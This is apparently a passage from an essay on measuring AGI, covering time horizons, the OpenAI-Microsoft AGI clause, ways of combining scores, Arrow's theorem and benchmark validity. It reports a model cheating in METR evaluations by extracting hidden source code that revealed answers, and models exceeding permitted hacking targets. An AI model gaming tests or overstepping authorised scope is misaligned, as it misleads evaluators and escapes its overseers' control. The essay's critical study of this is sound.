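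The difference matters because someone has to catch the failures. Suppose a professional needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check a machine's attempt, and she does the task herself whenever the attempt is bad. She spends an average of 4.5 hours per task if the machine succeeds half the time, and 2.4 hours if it succeeds 80% of the time. If the task takes her only two hours and checking still takes one, a machine that succeeds half the time saves her no time. A system with 50% reliability can therefore be worth paying for on long tasks if a person checks its work. A highly autonomous system has no such check, so its higher-reliability horizon is more relevant to OpenAI's definition.

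Requiring 100% reliability would be too strict, because people also fail. METR calculates its human times only from successful attempts, so a time horizon does not show whether the system succeeds more or less often than the professionals who tried the same tasks. Publishing the professionals' success rates next to the system's would make the comparison more complete.

A system may also cheat on some of the tasks it appears to complete. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts. Counting them as successes would credit Sol with work that no employer would accept, but counting them all as failures might overlook tasks that Sol could have completed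 without cheating.

The gap is larger between these horizons and those for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. Faisal reports that, at 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times higher.

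Those longer figures are Naam's estimates from other benchmark scores, not METR's measurements. He considers the objection that some tasks employees give to a model may be impossible as stated. But a factor of 30 or more would be hard to explain by impossible tasks alone. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and results a program can check. It compares a two-hour task with what a new employee could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would be faster.

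Tests on messier work support the idea that this difference matters. Faisal reports that METR had models design AI evaluations for its own research, and that its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Both organisations do specialised research, so their staff set a high standard, and the results may not carry over to routine office work.

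### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI's contract with its largest investor, Microsoft, once gave the term AGI legal and financial consequences. OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before then. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a more specific criterion. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

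Profit is a very poor measure of general ability, although it is easier to check than reasoning. A narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions, while a company that built a machine able to do every job might earn almost nothing if competitors had built the same machine and forced down its price. Because the reported criterion was the ability to generate the profits, OpenAI might have been able to claim AGI before earning them. That claim would have required a forecast of prices, costs and competition.

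The definition makes more sense as a term of a contract. Investors had funded OpenAI in return for a limited share of its profits, and the figure meant that Microsoft's rights would end when those investors could expect to have been paid in full. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that anyone assessing a definition should examine who wrote it, who certifies the result and who gains from a particular verdict.

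In October 2025 the companies announced a revised agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, but Microsoft would still keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. In the announcement, the companies did not say what test the panel would apply. In April 2026 they announced that the revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so the payments no longer depend on a definition of AGI.

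### Ability and adoption

Economic measures, especially profits, are imperfect tests of ability because they also depend on adoption, law and cost. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change how they worked. They designed GDPval to measure what models can do before companies widely adopt them.

Laws and costs can both stop a capable system from replacing workers. Suppose a system checks prescriptions more accurately than any pharmacist, and one country lets it work alone while its neighbour requires a pharmacist's signature. A test of AGI that counted the jobs replaced might pass this system in the first country and fail it in the second. Similarly, a system that needs $500 of computing to do an hour's work will not replace someone who earns $50 an hour, even if its work is better.

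Users also differ in how much they get out of the same model. OpenAI calls the gap between what its systems can do and what people do with them "capability overhang". It reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing for reasoning as a typical user. Low economic impact is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks ability.

The objection is much stronger against tests that count profits or lost jobs than against tests in which a machine does the work and someone judges the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that economic definitions can't settle whether a system is AGI without evidence that AI has replaced labour. This requirement is too strict for the Charter's definition, because a system can outperform people at a job before anyone employs it. GDPval and Ng's test can supply evidence that a system outperforms people, but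 neither yet covers enough work to show whether it does so at "most" work.

Ng defends work as a criterion on the grounds that it matches what the public expects. He thinks people take AGI to mean that computers are as intelligent as humans and can do most or all knowledge work. He argues that when companies announce AGI by an easier standard, they mislead students who avoid certain fields and executives deciding where to invest.

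This is a good reason to test systems on real jobs, but these people also need to know about adoption. A student considering pharmacy needs to know whether a machine can check prescriptions and whether the law will let it. If a single measure combined the two, a low score could mean either that the machine makes mistakes or that the law requires a signature. The next model might make fewer mistakes, but removing the signature requirement would take new legislation.

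## Combining many scores into one

A test that covers many abilities or jobs produces many scores, and ranking systems by a single number requires a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while system B scores 80 on all ten. A leads 91 to 80 on the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. But A trails 79.4 to 80 on the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and 52.6 to 80 on the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The average of 91 alone doesn't show that A almost completely lacks one ability.

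Which mean is suitable depends on how many abilities each task requires. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that a system succeeds at a step requiring that ability. If every task requires just one ability, picked at random, A succeeds 91% of the time and B 80%. If a task requires all ten abilities in turn and fails if any step fails, A succeeds 10% of the time and B 10.7%. The geometric mean always ranks systems by their chance of completing the ten-step task. Few test scores are probabilities of this kind, but a tester who takes a plain average is in effect assuming that each task needs only one ability.

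### A mean with an adjustable penalty for weakness

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati brings these means under one formula, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the system's scores, from 0 to 100.
- n is the number of scores.
- p is an exponent that sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. For system A at p = 0.5, nine of the scores have a square root of 10 and the tenth has a square root of 3.16. The average of these square roots is 9.32, and squaring it gives 86.8.

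A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero and rules out calculating the harmonic mean, which would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor, which works out to one millionth of full marks in his published results.

His coherence score is the average of M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1, so he doesn't have to choose a single exponent. He applied it to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

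| Exponent p | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 91.0 | 80 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 80 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 79.4 | 80 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 67.6 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 52.6 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **76.7** | **80** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, though its ten domain scores average 57%. GPT-5 stays ahead of GPT-4, but its total falls by more than half, almost entirely because it scored zero on long-term memory storage.

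That makes the coherence score very sensitive to the floor. If the floor were 1% instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%. Equivalently, raising memory storage from 0% to 1% would add about 12 points to the coherence score, while raising hearing from 60% to 100% would add fewer than two. Since the zero comes from coarse grading, the score depends most on the least precise part of the data.

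The average also depends on the range of exponents. If one of a system's scores is zero, M(p) is close to zero for most negative exponents, so half of the range adds almost nothing to the average. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 45%.

The result also depends on how finely a tester divides the abilities. Fourati calls 24% an upper bound because the domain scores are themselves averages. Within hearing, for example, GPT-5 has full marks for speech recognition, two-thirds for voice, and zeros for phonetics, rhythm and music. A weighted geometric mean of these subscores reduces its hearing score from 60% to 1.4%. But any broad ability will contain a zero somewhere if a tester divides it finely enough, so the same rule could reduce almost any system's score to nearly zero.

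Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. This is weak support, since ARC-AGI-2 scores measure something different from the combined score. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 a few months later would mean that general ability had tripled.

He also applied the measure to four models' scores on 17 benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. These scores include a real case of the reversal between A and B. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, by 58.2 to 56.5, but loses on the geometric mean, by 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal depends on one benchmark, a test of understanding what is on a screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

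### Should one weakness sink the total?

Fourati argues for a penalty on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, and lasting knowledge relies on long-term memory. Engineers also find that the weakest component often limits a whole system. He concludes that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however well it does on other abilities.

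GPT-5's profile is evidence against treating every weakness this way. It has full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so the lack of storage evidently does not prevent it from doing mathematics in a single session. That lack would matter much more in a job that lasts for months and requires the system to learn from its mistakes.

Tools and people can also compensate for some weak abilities. Suppose a set of notes or a colleague raises A's tenth score from 10 to 70. A's chance of completing the ten-step task then rises from 10% to 70%. The same help leaves B's chance at 10.7%, because B already scores 80 on that ability. One deep weakness can be easier to fix than ten mild ones, although the geometric and harmonic means rank A below B.

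Krakauer treats tools as part of intelligence. In his view, testing a model without the tools it normally uses is like testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. He points out that much of what distinguishes human thought, including mathematics and science, developed through writing and other tools rather than through changes in the brain.

A heavy penalty is therefore reasonable when other abilities depend on the missing one and no affordable help can replace it. A fixed exponent cannot make this distinction, because the formula treats all abilities alike. If a tester listed long-term memory and sense of rhythm as domains, the formula would penalise a system equally for lacking either.

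### What a general factor is

A single total would lose little information if AI systems had a general factor like the one that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for people in 1904. Researchers look for one in three steps:

1. They rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
2. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls as the other rises.
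3. They find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between the people or systems tested.

Statisticians call that sum the first principal component. With two tests, each system can be plotted as a dot on a graph. If the dots lie close to a rising line, a system's position along the line almost determines both of its scores. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the line accounts for 90% of the variation. With five tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60%. Factor analysis is a similar method that also separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

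### The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers had not tested every model on every benchmark, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. He could compare eight of the benchmarks with one another, and all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82.

His main analysis covers the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component accounts for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of people.

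Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He also analysed models released within a few months of one another, where the trend has little effect.

| Models | Number | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
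| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The share on four of the benchmarks fell further, to 64%, among models released from September 2024 onwards, but this figure comes from only four models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. Until early 2024 developers mostly built larger versions of the same kind of model, then began training some for long chains of reasoning, programming or tool use.

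The general factor is unlikely to be due to chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores to destroy any relationship between benchmarks, the first component for seven models explained more than 58% of the variance in only about one shuffle in twenty. The evidence for the factor's decline is weaker, since each period has just seven models. Saturation could also explain some of the decline. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance. This lowers correlations even if no model has specialised.

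Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative once he subtracts the general factor, and he takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. The negative average is not evidence of such a trade-off, because the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. If a model is above its general level on one benchmark, it has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern within the remainders, where MATH correlates positively with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, may still be informative.

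### Why a factor among models need not be an ability inside one

A general factor describes differences between systems. Newer cars tend to have better brakes, radios and headlights, so an analysis of cars from several decades would find a strong general factor, even though no part of any car corresponds to it. The factor would appear because engineers improved all of these parts over the same period, though separately.

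Similarly, if developers use more data and computing for each new language model, its programming and its knowledge of history may both improve even if they depend on entirely separate mechanisms. Psychologists have disputed for over a century whether a single underlying ability explains why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without such an ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would cause people to do well on many tests.

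Yet he also suggests that progress towards AGI should appear as a single component accounting for more and more of the variation. This confuses how scores vary across a group of models with how capable each model is. Suppose one model scores 10 on every test, another scores 20 and a third scores 30. A single component accounts for all of the variation, although none of the models is any good. Now suppose one model scores 95 on the first of two tests and 99 on the second, while another model scores the reverse. Scores on the two tests are negatively correlated, although both models are excellent at both.

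If benchmarks share a strong general factor, they mostly rank models in the same order, so the choice of weights will rarely change the overall ranking. But this applies only to the benchmarks in the analysis. Krakauer's five include no test of long-term memory or hearing, so his 90% figure is compatible with GPT-5's very uneven profile.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

If no single ability lies behind the scores, testers might do better to stop looking for one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of machine intelligence combine three assumptions:

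- Generality: a system should do well across many tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property that explains success on the tasks.

They would keep only generality, because stability fails when people find new uses for AI, and realism adds nothing if overlapping tasks can explain the correlations. They also find that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI often do not score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. ARC-AGI is therefore a poor guide to which answers people prefer, but it may still measure intelligence, since users may prefer an answer for its style.

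To show that generality needs neither of the other assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example explains the assumptions well but is a weak argument, because the first robot faces the same incompatible demands and Dhar and colleagues just stipulate that it copes with them.

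Their first definition of generality is a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is an arithmetic mean, so A would beat B if the ten abilities were equally common. The tester must also choose the distribution, a step that Majumdar identified as decisive.

They then argue that a mean is not enough, because two systems with the same mean may fail on very different tasks. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, they plot a system's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely its successes spread along the difficulty scale, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread.

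Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to level 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both have a mean of 50%, but the first has a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.15. The distinction is useful because a user can predict where the first system will fail. However, a system that solves every task gets only 0.11, while one that solves only the tasks up to level 1 gets 3.5. By itself the measure favours weak systems, so it makes sense only alongside a measure of how much a system can do.

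Dhar and colleagues also point out that averaging over more independent tasks reduces the error in estimating a system's general performance. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the error, provided the tasks are a random sample. Adding thousands of questions about the same ten tasks does not help a tester predict how the system would do on an eleventh.

### Arrow's theorem and the ranking of AI systems

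Every rule for combining scores has drawbacks, and a theorem about voting shows that some of them are unavoidable. *On the Arrowian Impossibility of Machine Intelligence Measures*, by James Oswald, Thomas Ferguson and Selmer Bringsjord, appears in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, which lists the contents of a conference in Reykjavik. The paper's title refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out this problem.

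One can apply Arrow's theorem to AI by treating each test as a voter and each system as a candidate. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) does this with the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure. According to *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

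Arrow's conditions then become the following:

- Any results: the rule must work for every possible set of rankings by the tests.
- Unanimity: if every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tests rank those two, whatever other systems take part.
- No dictator: no single test decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.

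The overall ranking must also rank every pair of systems and contain no cycles. With at least three systems and a finite number of tests, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all of these conditions.

Majority voting across tests, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three tests rank three systems X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. X beats Y on two tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the majority results form a cycle.

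Awarding points for rank avoids circles but violates independence. Suppose systems X, Y and Z finish in that order on three tests and in the order Y, Z, X on two others. First place earns two points and second place earns one. Y wins with seven points to X's six. If the tester removes Z, which came last overall, X beats Y on three of the five tests and wins. A company could therefore change which of two leading models comes first by entering a weak third one.

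*(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) extends Arrow's result to machine learning and suggests that neither more data nor larger models alone would remove the problem.

### Which condition to give up

The easiest restriction to drop is that the combining rule may use only rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that Arrow's theorem depends on this often hidden assumption, and that rules without a dictator become possible once scores are comparable. The arithmetic mean is one such rule, but it requires a point on one test to be worth as much as a point on another, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

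The geometric mean can rank systems even when the tests don't share a unit. If a tester doubles every system's score on one test, all the geometric means rise by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But each test does need a meaningful zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25%. Subtracting this turns scores of 50% and 30% into 25% and 5%, so the higher score goes from less than twice the lower one to five times it.

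A tester could instead give up a complete ranking, and rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This rule ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4 but leaves A and B unranked. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* also uses a partial order, in which some pairs of agents remain unranked. A partial order is the safest choice when the tests have no common unit, but it often can't rank uneven systems.

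The theorem requires a finite number of voters, and Alexander uses the fact that Legg and Hutter's set of environments is infinite. He chooses an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of environments are decisive, meaning that they can settle a vote. For any set, either it or the set of all remaining environments is decisive, but not both, and the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. If there are finitely many environments, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a decisive set containing just one environment, which is the dictator. No such set need exist when there are infinitely many. The method is useful for proving theorems, but a tester could not apply it, because mathematicians can show only that suitable ultrafilters exist, not construct a usable one.

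The requirement that the rule handle any results matters less when a general factor is strong. If every test ranked the systems in the same order, there would be no conflict to resolve. Krakauer's correlations suggest that rankings roughly agree across some text-based benchmarks, but adding tests of abilities in which models differ sharply would bring the conflicts back.

A tester may not need to rank systems to decide whether one is an AGI. A rule such as "at least the human median in each of ten faculties" can be applied to one system at a time, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. Under such a rule, a system that fell just short in one faculty would fail and one that barely met the standard in all ten would pass, even if most users would find the first system more useful.

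## From benchmark scores to claims of general capability

Combining scores makes sense only if each score measures the ability it stands for. The claim that a model is generally capable because it did well on a list of benchmarks depends on three inferences: from the model's answers to a fair score, from the score to an ability, and from several abilities to generality. Results from 2026 show how each inference can fail.

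### From test items to a score

A benchmark score is fair if the model would do about as well on new items of the same kind. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it checked this for ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have inflated these scores, OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

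Contamination may explain only part of the drop. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses), which may be a stricter criterion than the original one. A tester could try to separate these explanations with a model whose training data predates both sets. That model could not have seen either set in training, so any difference between its two scores would come from difficulty or scoring. But a model that old might score close to zero on both. Astra beat Sol on both versions, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

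Even without contamination, developers can raise a score by choosing the settings after seeing the results. OpenAI's launch figures give each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any task at every level. If a tester runs it on 100 tasks at each of six levels and reports only the best result, that result will average about 56%. Extra effort often does help, so some of the gain may be real, but the published maximum doesn't show how much.

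### From a score to an ability

Even a fair score may reflect only the kind of task in the test. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, almost the same as Astra's 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI also lists as a coding test, Gemini scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap, since changing only the harness moved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. Whatever the cause, anyone who had seen only the DeepSWE results would have judged the two models equally good at programming.

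A model can also get the right answer without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. In METR's tests, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. OpenAI later measured a related tendency by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. A scorer who checks only the final answer can't tell whether a model did the assigned task or got around it, so testers also need to examine how the model reached the answer.

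### From several abilities to generality

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra range widely. The table compares some of them with the scores that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (difficult academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
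| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the drop from 97.6% on one test to 41.4% on AutomationBench does not by itself show that Astra has a jagged profile. Astra's 41.4% is the best score OpenAI lists for AutomationBench, so the test may be hard. Astra would have a serious weakness if skilled office workers averaged 95% on it, but would be at their level if they averaged 40%.

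The comparison with Fable 5.1 is better evidence of unevenness. Astra leads by about ten points on FrontierMath and AutomationBench but trails by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam. A composite score can hide such differences. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra and Sol tie at 61 on an index of several benchmarks, five points behind Fable 5.1. Yet Astra beats Sol by 23 points on AutomationBench and by 15 on FrontierMath. An index does not show gains like these if it omits the tests on which they occurred, or if lower scores on other tests cancel them out.

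A list of scores can also leave out an ability. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3% on two tests of finding information in very long texts, but it reports no test of remembering a fact from one session to the next, so an average of the published scores could not show a weakness in that kind of memory.

### Trade-offs between the two kinds of test

A capability-based test can correct some of these failures because the examiner can set a new task when a success looks suspicious, but it also has weaknesses.

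| | Benchmark-based test | Capability-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to build, then usually low for each system, because a program can do the scoring | High for every system, because skilled examiners have to devise tasks and judge the results |
| Repeatability | High, if testers publish the harness, settings and number of attempts | Low, because two examiners will choose different tasks |
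| Resistance to tuning | Low once the items are public, better if they are private or new | High, because developers cannot train on tasks that nobody has written yet |
| Breadth | Narrow, because most items need a known answer or an automatic check | Potentially wide, because examiners can include open-ended work, though their time is limited |
| Examiner bias | Low during scoring, but the designer's choice of items still affects the result | High, because the examiner decides what to try, how much help to give and what counts as success |
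| Shelf life | Short, because the items stay the same while models improve | Long, because examiners can make the tasks harder |

The cost advantage of benchmarks shrinks when the tasks are long. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of effort in each of two harnesses, which cost about $359,000 in total. The foundation paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game, so 500 sessions would have cost much less, at $57,500 before bonuses.

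Saturation is already visible in OpenAI's figures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, all six models in its comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, so the test no longer distinguishes them well. An examiner who found that every model could answer such questions would instead move on to harder ones.

Improving a test on one row of the table often makes it worse on another. OpenAI's use of recent vulnerabilities made its test more resistant to contamination but harder to repeat. A tester in 2027 will need either a new set, which may differ in difficulty, or the old one, which newer models may have seen in training. A fixed benchmark is usually better for comparing models released in the same month, but when deciding whether a model has an ability at all, the examiner's freedom to change the task matters more than repeatability.

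### Can correct answers show general intelligence?

Some critics think neither kind of test could establish general intelligence from correct answers alone. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from correct answers commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A generally intelligent system would answer correctly, but so might a system that is not generally intelligent. He gives the example of missing cookies, which do not reveal who took them.

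One of Roitblat's examples is WinoGrande, a benchmark based on earlier puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. In one such puzzle, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to work out who was afraid. The benchmark is meant to test common sense, but a model might succeed because the word "feared" occurs more often near "councillors" than near "demonstrators". Roitblat thinks Chollet's grid puzzles have a similar problem. People could label every likely pattern with its rule, and a model trained on those labels would only be reproducing their reasoning.

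He also uses a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two squares of the same colour are removed from opposite corners. A computer could try every arrangement. A better method is to notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the board now has 32 of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover it. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second also applies to larger boards without a new search.

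Roitblat accepts benchmarks when the task is itself the goal, such as reading X-rays, but objects to treating success as proof of something more general. He adds that people do much of the work for which models get credit, because people choose the problems, the training data, the network's structure and the prompt. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". He discusses a 2024 medical study that compared a language model working alone with physicians, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study compared prompts rather than intelligence.

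Roitblat is right that success does not logically prove general intelligence, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be using a general method or to have memorised answers. If both explanations give a 90% chance of passing a public test, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If the tester instead writes new variants that a general method would pass 90% of the time and memorisation only 10%, a pass raises the probability of the general method from 50% to 90%. A tester could apply this approach to the chessboard puzzle by changing the size of the board and seeing how long the solver takes. Roitblat calls for experiments of this kind, so his argument is more an objection to poorly chosen tests than to testing.

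His claims about what models cannot do have held up less well. In 2025 he wrote that models could report known insights but could not solve insight problems without a known answer. For more than a decade, the best result on prime gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra can't have recalled that result, because nobody had found it before. Improving a bound may take less insight than seeing a problem in a new way, but that objection is harder to make about the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's internal model. The argument about human help still applies to autonomy, because people chose both problems.

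### Does evidence accumulate as it does for people?

In a *Nature* commentary in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued the opposite, that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they would judge machines the way people judge one another, from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They hold that no single test is decisive, "but evidence accumulates".

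In the commentary, Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes three tiers of evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals in olympiads (international competitions for school students), PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four academics think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would exclude nearly all people. They also think that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like design, since no person is perfect or knows everything, and the brain is only one way to build a mind.

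The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in a comment on Daily Nous, that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. This shows that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but it is a weak objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Letters and spaces alone allow about 10^143 different messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no real system could store a separate reply to each message. Maudlin accepts that the table is impractical and says his point is conceptual.

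His stronger objection is that when people infer intelligence from behaviour, they also use what they know about the source of the behaviour. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look more closely after learning that convincing imitations were common. A person who solves a hard equation can almost certainly also recognise objects and remember yesterday, because people's brains are broadly alike. Solving the same equation is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities. Chen and his colleagues are right that people get credit for general intelligence on weaker evidence than already exists for models, but this is partly because everyone already knows so much about people.

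Test results must also be reasonably independent for the evidence to accumulate. If a model with a general method is nine times as likely to pass each of three tests as a model without one, passing all three favours a general method by 729 to 1, provided the results are independent. But if the developer trained the model on problems similar to those in all three tests, the second and third passes may add almost nothing to the first.

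The three tiers measure difficulty better than breadth. Chen and his colleagues begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A model could reach the second tier in mathematics, science and writing and still be unable to remember what a colleague told it last week. Another commenter on Daily Nous compares this weakness to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and thinks such deficits do not stop someone from being generally intelligent. The comparison supports the commentary's conclusion under an everyday notion of intelligence, but it does not show that a model with this weakness meets the commentary's opening definition.

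Daniel Story, also commenting there, thinks the definition shifts during the argument. It starts with human tasks, but when critics say that some of those tasks require a body, Chen and his colleagues call this requirement a bias towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

The commentary also conflicts with Chollet's definition. Critics point out that models need far more data than children do. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one. This is a good answer if intelligence means what someone can do now. But Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and by that definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

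### Achievement and intelligence

Psychologists have long had to separate what people have practised from what they can work out for themselves. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence, in people or machines, as the greatest capacity to complete new tasks under standard conditions with objective scoring. Achievement, by contrast, is what someone has learned to do in a particular area through teaching or practice. A bar exam measures achievement, because candidates study for it.

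Practice can raise a score enormously without improving anything else. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After about 250 hours of practice, one student in an experiment could repeat 68 and another could repeat 82. In another study, training people to remember digits did not even improve their memory for letters. Someone who knew only that a student could recall 82 digits would greatly overestimate that student's memory for other things.

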